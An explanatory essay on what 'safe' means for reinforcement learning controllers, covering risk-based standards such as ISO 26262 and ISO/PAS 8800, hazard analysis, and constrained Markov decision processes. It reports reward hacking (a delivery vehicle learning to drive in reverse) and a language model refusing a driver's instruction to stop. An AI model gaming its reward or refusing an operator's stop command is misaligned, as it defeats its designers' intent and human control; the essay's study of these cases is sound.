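# What it means for a reinforcement learning system to be safe: failure-centred and resilience-centred definitions

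## Learned controllers, hazards and safety arguments

Reinforcement learning (RL) builds a controller by trial and error. Designers write a formula that scores what happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well, so the designers don't specify what the controller should do in each situation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists drone racing and four-legged walking among RL's uses in robotics, and other engineers have also tried it on heating plants and road vehicles. Somebody has to decide whether such a controller is safe when it moves something heavy, hot or fragile.

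Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "safe RL" heavily overloaded and sort its published uses into four groups: consistent performance, keeping to constraints, pursuing the right objective, and accepting human intervention. Safety engineers, who were assessing aircraft and reactors long before learned controllers existed, have their own definitions. Comparing all these definitions requires some terms from both fields.

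### The learning loop

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how an RL controller ran the hot-water network at the ETA Research Factory in Germany. The network has two cogeneration units (gas-fired machines that produce heat and electricity together), a boiler, and a storage tank that can be charged or discharged.

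Every 180 seconds, the controller reads the state and picks an action. The state consists of the following: the tank temperatures, the heat demand, which machines are on, how long the cogeneration units have been running, the factory's electricity demand, and current energy prices. Each of the four devices has three settings, so there are 81 possible actions, minus any that would switch off a cogeneration unit before it has run for three hours. The plant responds, and a program computes a single number, the reward. Here, the program adds the money spent on gas, electricity and maintenance to penalties for water at the wrong temperature and for switching machines on, and the reward is the negative of that total. The policy is the rule that leads from state to action, usually a neural network with many adjustable weights. An episode is one complete practice run, here a simulated week of 3,360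 steps from a randomly drawn starting point. The training algorithm uses the rewards from the episodes to adjust the weights, and more simulated weeks follow.

What the algorithm tries to maximise is the expected total reward. Written out step by step, the quantity that Schoellig and colleagues define is:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \gamma^{3} r_3 + \cdots \big]$$

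Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ is the reward at the next, and so on. Each reward depends on the state at that step and the action taken in it. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the runs the policy might produce, which differ because demand, weather and noise vary. Training searches for the policy that makes $J(\pi)$ as large as possible.

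Two features of this formula affect safety, although neither was designed with safety in mind. The discount can make the controller short-sighted. With an illustrative $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a step of 180 seconds, a reward one day ahead carries less than one per cent of the weight of a reward now. The formula is also an average, so many good runs can outweigh one disastrous run.

Designers can discourage unwanted behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated delivery vehicle, which earns reward for getting closer to its destination, loses 0.1 for each step inside a zone that may damage the goods, and loses 10 for hitting an obstacle. A hundred steps in such a zone therefore count the same as one collision, and enough progress towards the destination can offset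 either. Designers can instead track unwanted events or exposure in a separate signal, called the cost, and set a limit on it that applies however much reward the system earns.

### Three moments at which to ask for safety

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt a working definition that requires safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" makes this requirement broad, because a system can be safe at one stage and unsafe at another.

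A policy has to explore before it performs well. In a teaching example from Schoellig and colleagues, a cart on a track learns to swing a pole upright and balance it, and with a set probability the program ignores what it has learned and pushes at random. Without such pushes it might never discover a better action, but on real hardware a random push can drive the cart into the end of the track. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while it gathers experience. The usual remedy is to explore in a simulator, as the heating engineers did, where mistakes don't damage real equipment. Another is offline RL, in which the algorithm learns only from recorded data. The resulting policy may then meet situations in use that the recordings barely covered.

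After training, engineers can freeze the policy, which means its weights no longer change, and then test it. What these tests can show depends on where they are run. The heating controller learned in a model that matched the plant's measured electricity to within 6% and its gas to within 5% over two days. Over 90 simulated days, its average shortfall below the target temperature was 0.9 kelvin, against 1.1 for the factory's ordinary rule-based controller. On the real plant, over three days, its shortfall was 3.5 kelvin against 1.1, and energy cost slightly more than under the rule-based controller. The trial was short, and Lademann and colleagues could not give both controllers the same starting conditions, so the small difference in cost is weak evidence, but a shortfall three times as large is harder to attribute to chance. The plant ran stably throughout, with the rule-based controller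 ready to take over whenever the buffer tank's temperature left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C while the factory was producing).

The remaining possibility is that the policy goes on learning in use. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) treats this as a problem in which the surroundings drift, the costs stay under constraint, and the policy must not lose what it learned earlier, a fault that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tests made at release then describe a policy that no longer exists. Zhou and colleagues conclude that old safety evidence stays usable only while the assumptions behind it still hold, and that the evidence has to cover the whole sequence of updates. If the probability of a violation in round $k$ is at most $\delta_k$, the most one can say about $K$ rounds together is

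$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k$$

If the guarantee for each round allows a 1% chance of failure, the bound over fifty rounds is 50%. The true figure may be much lower, but a guarantee for one round does not cover the system's lifetime. *Position* (2026), which argues for learning after deployment, says that freezing the policy is also dangerous, because a fixed policy gets worse as the world changes.

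"Adaptation" can mean a change in behaviour or a change in the rule that produces it. A heating controller with a fixed rule still chooses different settings when the demand for heat changes, because the rule takes demand as an input. A policy that keeps learning changes the rule itself, and only in this case were the release tests run on a rule that is no longer in use.

### Losses, hazards, risk and the safety case

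*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) illustrates engineers' safety vocabulary with a gas canister. The hazard is the high pressure of the gas inside, and the accident is a violent rupture. A wall strong enough for more than the expected pressure and a relief valve that opens before the wall gives way are both mitigations, because each makes the accident less likely. The hazard remains, since the canister would be useless without pressure.

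Bragg and Habli define a hazard loosely, as a potential source of harm. The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines it more tightly in her method of hazard analysis, which Thomas (2013) explains for students in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*. A loss is an outcome such as death, injury, property damage, pollution or mission failure. A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. For the canister, the hazard might be a pressure close to what the wall can bear, and the worst surroundings might be a fire in the storeroom with somebody standing nearby. The list of losses depends on the people affected. The Eclipse Foundation reproduces examples from the handbook of Leveson's method, and they include the loss of customer satisfaction.

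The tighter definition suits learned controllers because a hazard becomes a region of the same state space that the RL loop moves through. The fit is imperfect, though, because a hazard can depend on a quantity that the controller does not observe. For example, the heating controller cannot determine exactly how much heat its storage tank holds, since the water settles in layers and each tank has only three temperature sensors.

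Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The American National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates the range the concept has to cover with reactor meltdowns, which are very rare and catastrophic, and car crashes, which are frequent and moderate. The canister's relief valve lowers the probability of a rupture. Moving the canister behind a blast wall would make a rupture less harmful without changing its probability.

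Safety is different from reliability. Leveson (1995), as quoted by the systems-safety researcher Ladkin, defines reliability as the probability that a component performs its intended function for a set time under set conditions, and safety as "freedom from accidents or losses". For example, a relief valve that opens at exactly its rated pressure is reliable. But if it is fitted to a canister whose wall fails at a lower pressure, the canister can burst before the valve opens, even though every part works as intended.

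A safety case is the argument that a system, such as the canister, is safe enough to use. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, taken from one of the ministry's standards, requires a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given environment. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues add that the argument must explain how the evidence supports the claim. Burst-test results are therefore not a safety case until someone explains why they bear on this canister. The argument also applies only to the stated application and environment, so a case for canisters in a cool storeroom does not cover one left in a hot van. For automated vehicles and similar systems, the corresponding limits are the specific operating conditions for which the designers built the system.

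### Why a learned policy strains older practice

Safety engineers have traditionally followed the V-model, in which they analyse the requirements, write a specification, design and build to it, and then verify the result against it. The National Academies committee observes that the many techniques for validating software are generally not compatible with machine learning that is "not specification driven". An RL policy is an extreme case. Its engineers write the reward, the list of available actions and often a simulator, and training then produces a set of weights. A reviewer can read the training code line by line but cannot read the policy that way, because no design document specifies what each weight is for.

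The heating network is a mild example of this problem. The controller kept its storage tank switched on permanently, flipped often between charging and discharging, and left the second cogeneration unit idle. Lademann and colleagues had to reconstruct the causes afterwards, and attributed the pattern to missing price and demand forecasts, the weights in the reward, and a discount factor that undervalued the future. The pattern did no harm and even helped to keep the plant stable, but an engineer could not have checked it for departures from the design, because nobody had specified how the controller should behave.

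The older analytical tools also focus on things that break. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the failures that could produce it, and failure modes and effects analysis traces what would happen if each component failed. But a policy can lead to a loss when nothing has broken, by doing what earned reward in training. Researchers call this reward hacking when the behaviour that scores best is behaviour nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues imagine their delivery vehicle learning to drive everywhere in reverse, which the reward permits but which could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its load. They also point out that engineers can seldom label a single action safe or unsafe. A sharp left turn may be right or disastrous depending on what comes next, so engineers have to check whole sequences of behaviour.

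Bragg and Habli attribute part of the problem to a loss of predictability, because the program that runs tomorrow may decide differently from the one running today. This applies mainly to a policy that keeps learning, since engineers can run a frozen policy so that the same input always produces the same output. Freezing the policy therefore addresses predictability but does not supply the missing specification. The mathematics of the basic method does not fill that gap either. Schoellig and colleagues list model-free RL, which learns without a model of how the system moves, as having no built-in guarantees, so engineers have to add something that provides them. What they add and what they test for depend on what they mean by "safe".

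### Five meanings of "safe"

Five definitions are in use for systems of this kind.

- A system is safe when its risk stays below the level that society accepts for that use.
- A policy is safe when the cost it runs up, usually as an average over many runs, stays within a set limit.
- A controller is safe when it keeps the system inside a set of permitted states, or can always bring it back there.
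- A system is safe when it can go on succeeding as conditions vary, including in ways that nobody foresaw.
- A system is safe when everything that controls it, people and organisations included, enforces the constraints that prevent the losses its stakeholders have named.

Safety engineers distinguish two styles of assurance, which the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel named Safety-I and Safety-II. Failure-centred assurance, or Safety-I, aims to show that "as few things as possible go wrong", in the wording that Bragg and Habli quote, while resilience-centred assurance, or Safety-II, aims to show that "as many things as possible go right". The definitions by risk, by cost and by permitted states are closer to the failure-centred style, since each identifies something unwanted and requires evidence that it stays rare, limited or absent. The provision for returning to a permitted state adds some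 recovery, which is a resilience idea. The resilience-centred definition proper is success under varying conditions. The whole-system definition is harder to place. It is nearer the failure-centred side because it starts from losses to prevent, but it allows for losses that happen without a component breaking, and it relies on feedback to keep the constraints in force while the system runs.

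## Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

Regulated industries mostly use the first definition, under which a system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. The National Academies committee describes safety engineering as searching for every harm a system could cause, estimating the risk of each, and changing the design until that risk is low enough.

The best evidence for this approach comes from commercial aviation. In 2022 the fatality risk for jet airliners was 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. This record shows that engineers working to risk targets can build extremely safe machines, but it doesn't prove that the definition is right, because pilot training and accident investigation also contributed.

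Engineers can also easily split a risk target for the whole system into targets for its parts, often as safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4. The committee suggests level 1 for traffic lights at a junction and level 4 for an airliner's electronic flight controls. Higher levels require more redundancy, more testing and tighter limits on use. A supplier can then build a part to its level without analysing the whole aircraft.

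Regulators can also enforce a limit on risk. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, acts when it finds a defect "posing an unreasonable risk to safety". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that the agency looks for a behaviour or design flaw that it can tie to a pattern of losses, and can then require a recall. It would be much harder for the agency to order a recall on the grounds that a car adapts poorly to surprises.

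The tolerable level of risk is a social choice that varies with the setting. People may accept more risk in a military aircraft than in the same model flown by an airline, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than passengers would today.

A risk figure also depends on how the analyst combines probability with severity. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) illustrates this with a small power grid. A moderate blackout has a probability of 0.10 and leaves 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand unmet, while a severe one has a probability of 0.01 and leaves 1,000 MWh unmet. The operator can pay to eliminate one or the other.

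| Design | Expected unmet demand (MWh) | Probability of losing more than 10 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.5 | 0.11 |
| Eliminate moderate blackouts | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| Eliminate severe blackouts | 1.5 | 0.10 |

An operator who minimises expected loss would eliminate the severe blackouts, and one who minimises the chance of failure would eliminate the moderate ones. Eisenberg and Alderson reserve "risk" for expected loss and call the chance of failure "reliability". If a severe blackout meant losing 100 MWh instead of 1,000, both operators would eliminate the moderate ones. The choice therefore depends on the size of a rare event, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

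### The chain of definitions in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which concerns harm from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Koopman and Widen set out its core definitions, each of which relies on the next:

- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.
- Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".
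- Risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.
- Harm is physical injury or damage to people.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour.
- Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or behaviour that departs from the design intent.

ISO 26262's definition of harm is narrower than Leveson's definition of loss, which includes damage to property. A delivery vehicle that ruins only its cargo has therefore caused a loss in Leveson's method but no harm under ISO 26262.

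To apply the chain, engineers pair each hazard with a driving situation, such as brake failure on a motorway. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved could control it. The three ratings determine how much protection the hazard needs. The controllability rating is hard to apply to a vehicle with no driver.

The industry treats a vehicle as safe when no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding the risks up. For example, two hundred unrelated hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing injury in a year, together amount to about one chance in 5,000. UL 4600, a later standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks.

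### Hazards with nothing broken

The last link in the chain is the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it does what its designers intended, and this assumption fails for RL. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse because the reward permits it. Whether it is malfunctioning depends on what counts as the design intent. Driving in reverse is a malfunction if the intent is what the engineers had in mind, but nobody wrote that down. If the intent is instead the reward they wrote, the policy fulfils it, so there is no malfunction and hence no hazard, and the vehicle counts as safe even if it runs somebody over.

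ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills much of this gap. It keeps the older definitions of safety and risk but redefines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, whether or not anything has failed. It attributes such behaviour to two kinds of "functional insufficiency". Either the requirements leave something out (an insufficiency of specification), or the technology cannot do what the situation needs (a performance insufficiency), as when a radar pulse produces no return. An insufficiency may have no effect until a particular circumstance, which the standard calls a triggering condition, causes the vehicle to behave dangerously.

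Under ISO 21448, the reversing vehicle has an insufficient specification because its reward doesn't account for direction. A policy that brakes too late on wet roads because its simulator had only dry ones has a performance insufficiency. Engineers look for such cases by testing and driving, and try to shrink the set of unidentified dangerous scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable.

Koopman and Widen note that this method presumes engineers can complete the specification well enough before release. This is a demanding assumption for RL, because engineers would have to predict every way in which training might exploit the reward. The first test drive would reveal a vehicle that always reverses, but a policy that exploits its reward only in some rare arrangement of traffic could pass thousands of tests.

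Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, caution against attributing all of this to machine learning. Developers cannot foresee every situation on public roads, whether a controller learns its behaviour or follows rules written by hand. They want engineers to separate the risks that come from the open world from those that come from the learning method. On that view, RL introduces the risk that the reward doesn't match what its designers wanted, but any controller may encounter an unfamiliar road.

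### Fault trees and failure modes

A fault tree starts from the accident. Suppose the accident is that a delivery robot strikes a pedestrian.

1. The analyst writes the accident at the top of the tree.
2. Below it go its immediate causes: the controller doesn't brake, and the separate emergency stop doesn't act. An AND gate joins them because the accident needs both. An OR gate would mean that either was enough.
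3. The analyst breaks each cause down in the same way until reaching basic events with known failure rates, such as a snapped cable.
4. The analyst combines the probabilities, multiplying at AND gates if the causes are independent and, when they are small, roughly adding them at OR gates.

If the controller fails to brake in one encounter in 100, and the emergency stop fails in one in 1,000, the tree gives one collision per 100,000 encounters.

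For a learned policy, the analyst needs a probability for the basic event "the policy doesn't brake". A cable's failure rate comes from wear that manufacturers can measure, but a frozen policy doesn't wear out. It errs in certain situations, so its failure rate depends on how often those situations occur and may change when the robot moves to another town, even with the same software. Multiplying the probabilities is also doubtful, because fog could blind both the policy's camera and the emergency stop's sensor. The two may then fail together, and the true figure could be as high as one in 1,000.

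The National Academies committee doubts that learning alone can meet the strictest safety targets. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, but critical subsystems must have failure rates below $10^{-9}$. The comparison is loose, because the first rate is per image and the second is usually per hour of operation, and a single misread image need not cause an accident. But such low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate by testing. After $N$ hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/N$ per hour, so demonstrating a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour this way would take about three billion failure-free hours.

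Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction, from the parts to the accident.

1. The analyst lists the parts of the system.
2. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak.
3. The analyst traces what each failure would do to neighbouring parts and to the whole system.
4. The team rates each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, and deals with the worst first.

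A neural network has no parts of this kind, since no single weight has a distinct function that could fail. The analyst can instead treat the whole policy as one part and list its possible wrong outputs: not braking when it should, braking when it shouldn't, braking too weakly, or braking too late. The list is useful for identifying dangers to guard against, but it explains little about their causes. The failures are also hard to detect because a wrong braking command looks just like a right one.

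### When nobody knows the probabilities

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a badly compressed video is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing the probabilities, or knowing them only partly, for lack of information that someone could in principle gather.

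Varshney's target is the usual way of training a model on labelled examples, which minimises the average error over those examples:

$$R^{\text{emp}}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $h$ is the model, $x_i$ is one of $m$ training inputs, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. As $m$ grows, this average approaches the true average error if the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model is used on.

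Varshney gives several reasons why a low average loss is not enough for safety. The training examples may come from a different source than the cases the model is used on, and it may be impossible to tell. Some regions may contain so few examples that the model's predictions there are guesses. A model used on only a handful of patients may do much worse on them than its long-run average. $L$ also usually measures prediction error rather than injury.

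Varshney doesn't discuss RL, but the objections apply to it too, because $J(\pi)$ is also an average over training experience. The heating controller did worse on the real plant than in simulation, as one would expect if the two sources differ. RL adds a further complication because a policy's actions affect which states it reaches next, so changing the policy also changes the mix of situations it has to handle.

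One of Varshney's remedies copies the safety factor that engineers use when they build a bridge to bear more than its expected load. Let $\theta$ be the unknown condition, $R(h,\theta)$ the risk of model $h$ under that condition, and $R^*(\theta)$ the lowest risk that any model could achieve there. The designer then chooses the model that minimises the worst ratio:

$$\max_{\theta} \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

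Suppose two driving policies cause the following injuries per million trips. The numbers are invented.

| | Dry roads | Icy roads | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Policy A | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Policy B | 3 | 15 | 3 |

If 5% of trips are on ice, policy A averages 2.95 injuries and policy B 3.6, so A has the lower risk by the ordinary calculation. If more than about 7.4% of trips are on ice, B has the lower average. A designer who doesn't know the share of icy trips can still compute the worst ratio, and B is better on that measure.

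Some decision theorists would reject this step. They hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty, so the designer should make a best guess at the share of icy trips and use the average. With a best guess of 5%, they would choose A, which the worst-ratio rule would not select. The worst-ratio rule protects only against conditions that somebody has thought to include in the table, which omits flooded roads, for example.

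Varshney also recommends designs that remove a hazard altogether, procedures such as audits, and models that decline to answer when their confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This last approach can fail on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's confidence is usually low near the boundary between two answers, but far from the training data the position of that boundary is close to arbitrary, so confidence can be high for an input unlike anything the classifier was trained on. In a moving vehicle, a person may also be unable to take over in time.

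### Safer than a human driver

Positive risk balance compares a machine with the people it replaces, instead of setting a tolerable level of risk. An automated vehicle meets this standard if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen trace the idea to a report for the German transport ministry, where it was one of several conditions. Another barred vehicles from choosing victims by their personal characteristics. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise nevertheless centred their public case for safety on the comparison with human drivers.

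The total amount of harm does not show whether some of it has moved from one group to another. In a hypothetical city, human drivers injure 100 people a year, and automated vehicles covering the same distance would injure 75.

| People injured per year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 80 | 40 |
| On foot | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

Total injuries have fallen by a quarter, so the risk balance is positive, but pedestrian injuries have risen by three quarters. RL could produce this result without anyone choosing it. If the reward subtracts the same amount for every injury, training favours a policy that causes 75 injuries over one that causes 100, regardless of who is injured.

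A defender of the criterion can reply that keeping human drivers would leave 25 more people injured each year. This is a serious argument, but it succeeds only if a gain to passengers can make up for a loss to pedestrians, many of whom never ride in the vehicles. A city could avoid the question by requiring that no group does worse than before, but small increases in injuries would be hard to detect. With about 20 pedestrian injuries a year, chance commonly moves the count by four or five, so a rise to 24 could easily be chance, while a rise to 35 would stand out.

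Varshney suggests a related limit on the expected harm to a protected group divided by the expected harm to everyone else. He sets it as a minimum, such as four fifths, which makes sense for a ratio of benefits, but the limit on a ratio of harms has to be a maximum.

Koopman and Widen point out that the human baseline is also hard to establish, because it changes with the choice of drivers, roads and vehicles. A positive balance also does not guarantee the absence of unreasonable risk, because a vehicle with a good overall record can still have a dangerous defect, and robotaxis that obstruct fire crews may barely affect the crash totals. NHTSA has historically looked for defects, not at a vehicle's net balance.

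### Standards and regulators in 2026

The car industry's main document on learned components is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800. It keeps the established definition of safety, since it aims to support a claim of "absence of unreasonable risk". It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of AI components and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. Nolte and colleagues quote its definition of an AI model as something that produces an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge", which an RL policy fits. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) states that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still governs the complete vehicle function and the conventional parts.

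According to the specification's introduction, AI is too varied and changing too fast for detailed requirements, so each project has to construct its own safety argument. The specification isn't limited to particular methods, but its section on refining safety requirements for machine learning addresses supervised learning, in which every example has a correct answer. An RL engineer has no such answers to measure against. Nolte and colleagues add that systems that retrain themselves in use can be subject to "other requirements" under ISO/PAS 8800.

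The specification does cover the gap between a reward and what people want, under the heading of value alignment. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) quote the specification's definition, which calls for behaviour that fits both human values and the "expected human intent" for the system. The suggested measures include adversarial testing, ethical frameworks and reward modelling, but Feakins and colleagues find only a few short sections on the subject. They tested four language models as interpreters of spoken driving commands, and one refused an instruction to stop. Nothing in the car had broken, so the chain in ISO 26262 handles this sort of hazard badly.

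ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the more basic objection that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions while a driver stands by. A main attraction of the risk definition is that engineers can divide a target among the parts. If the objection is right, they cannot yet do so for the learned part.

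Outside the car industry, the general reference is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It describes methods for using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. The second approach fits RL most naturally, because much of the evidence of safety can come from the conventional guard.

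TR 5469 only describes methods, but its successor, TS 22440, sets requirements for the same three situations, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. BSI, the British standards body, says the successor applies to all types of AI and gives specific detail on machine learning. It was still in draft in spring 2026, when the comment period on part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April.

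In aviation, the European regulator EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI and expects them to "maintain the current level of safety", so the standard is aviation's existing record. The proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists supervised and unsupervised learning within its scope. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that a concept paper in June 2026 extended the agency's work to RL and to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. In September the agency had not yet responded to the comments on its first proposal. A second proposal is planned to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

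## Safety as a limit on what a policy may cost

RL researchers usually call a policy safe when its total cost stays within a limit. For the delivery vehicle, a designer might assign a cost of one to every step in a zone that may damage its load. The policy is then trained to earn as much reward as possible while staying within the limit.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes the learning loop: the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, the reward, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action but on nothing earlier. The constrained version adds a cost for each state and action, and a limit $d$. The usual problem is then

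$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_c^{t}\, c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, as before, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 1$, late costs count as much as early ones.

The limit can also apply to quantities other than the expected total cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common versions. In the table below, $U$ is the set of unsafe states, $\delta$ is a small probability and $d_t$ is the limit for step $t$. The last row covers two of the seven versions, one with a fixed limit and one whose limit changes from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road.

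| What has to stay within a limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t\big] \le d$ |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t \mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)\big] \le d$ |
| Chance of ever entering an unsafe state | $\Pr_{\pi}(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c_t] \le d_t$ for every $t$ |
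| Total cost, with probability one | $\Pr_{\pi}\big(\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t \le d\big) = 1$ |
| Cost at every step, with probability one | $\Pr_{\pi}(c_t \le d_t) = 1$ for every $t$ |

These conditions can disagree about which policy is safe. Suppose a vehicle makes trips of 100 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a damaging zone. Policy A enters the zone for one step on every trip, always at step 40. Policy B avoids the zone on 99 trips out of 100 but spends all of the other trip inside it. Both have an expected total cost of 1 per trip, so both satisfy a limit of 2 on that total. If the chance of entering the zone during a trip must stay below 5%, only B passes. Only B also passes if the expected cost at each step must stay below 0.05, because A's expected cost at step 40 is 1. If the total must stay within 25 on every trip, only A passes. Neither passes if every step must have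 zero cost.

All of these conditions are failure-centred, but recovery matters more under some than others. A vehicle that enters the zone and leaves at once incurs less total cost than one that stays, but both count equally towards the chance of ever entering.

### How the versions relate

Wachi and colleagues say that one problem can be transformed into another if every constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that allows exactly the same policies. In the simplest case, the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe state and 0 to every other state, so the expected total cost equals the expected number of visits to unsafe states.

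A limit on the total can also become a limit on each step. If the limit is 25 and the vehicle has already spent 20, the next step may cost at most 5. Costs are never negative, so the total stays within 25 exactly when no step costs more than the budget that remains. With discounting, the remaining budget $\eta_t$ follows the rule

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad \eta_0 = d$$

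The survey concludes that two versions of the constraint are the most general. One limits the expected cost at each step, and it covers the limits on expected total cost and on expected visits to unsafe states. The other requires the cost at each step to stay within a limit with probability one, where the limit can change from step to step. It covers the other two versions that hold with probability one.

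Despite this equivalence, the designer cannot write the step limits down in advance, because they depend on what the run has cost so far. In the expected version, the limit for each step is the average budget that remains under the policy itself, so it changes whenever training changes the policy. An ordinary policy also cannot respond to its remaining budget, because the budget is not part of the state it observes. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the remaining budget to the state and penalises every step after the budget runs out. A vehicle that has used 20 of its 25 units can then drive more cautiously than one that has used none.

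The chance of ever entering an unsafe state is related to the expected number of visits by Boole's inequality, which also gave the bound on violations over many rounds of updates. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For visits to unsafe states, this gives

$$\Pr(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr(s_t \in U) \;=\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)\Big]$$

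The indicator $\mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)$ is 1 if the state at step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, which gives the first equality. The second holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The last expression is the expected number of visits to unsafe states, without discounting, so a policy with at most 0.05 expected visits has at most a 5% chance of ever visiting an unsafe state.

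The reverse does not hold. Policy B enters the zone on only 1% of trips, but it makes 100 visits on each of those, so it averages one visit per trip. The inequality then shows only that its chance of entering is at most 100%. A limit of 0.05 expected visits would rule out B, although B easily meets the 5% target. Wachi and colleagues call such a substitute a conservative approximation, because it allows only policies that satisfy the original constraint, but not all of them. Researchers often accept this because the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is hard to optimise directly.

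### Variance, worst cases and certainty

Two policies with the same expected cost can spread it very differently across runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that costs nothing in 90 runs out of 100 and costs 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, yet one run in ten costs four times the limit.

Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with cost. If every unit of cost adds the same expected harm, ten runs at 100 do as much harm as a hundred runs at 10, and the average is the right measure. But some harm starts only after costs have built up. A motor may survive overheating briefly many times but burn out if it overheats for long. In such cases, a policy that concentrates its costs in a few runs is much worse than one with the same average cost that spreads them out.

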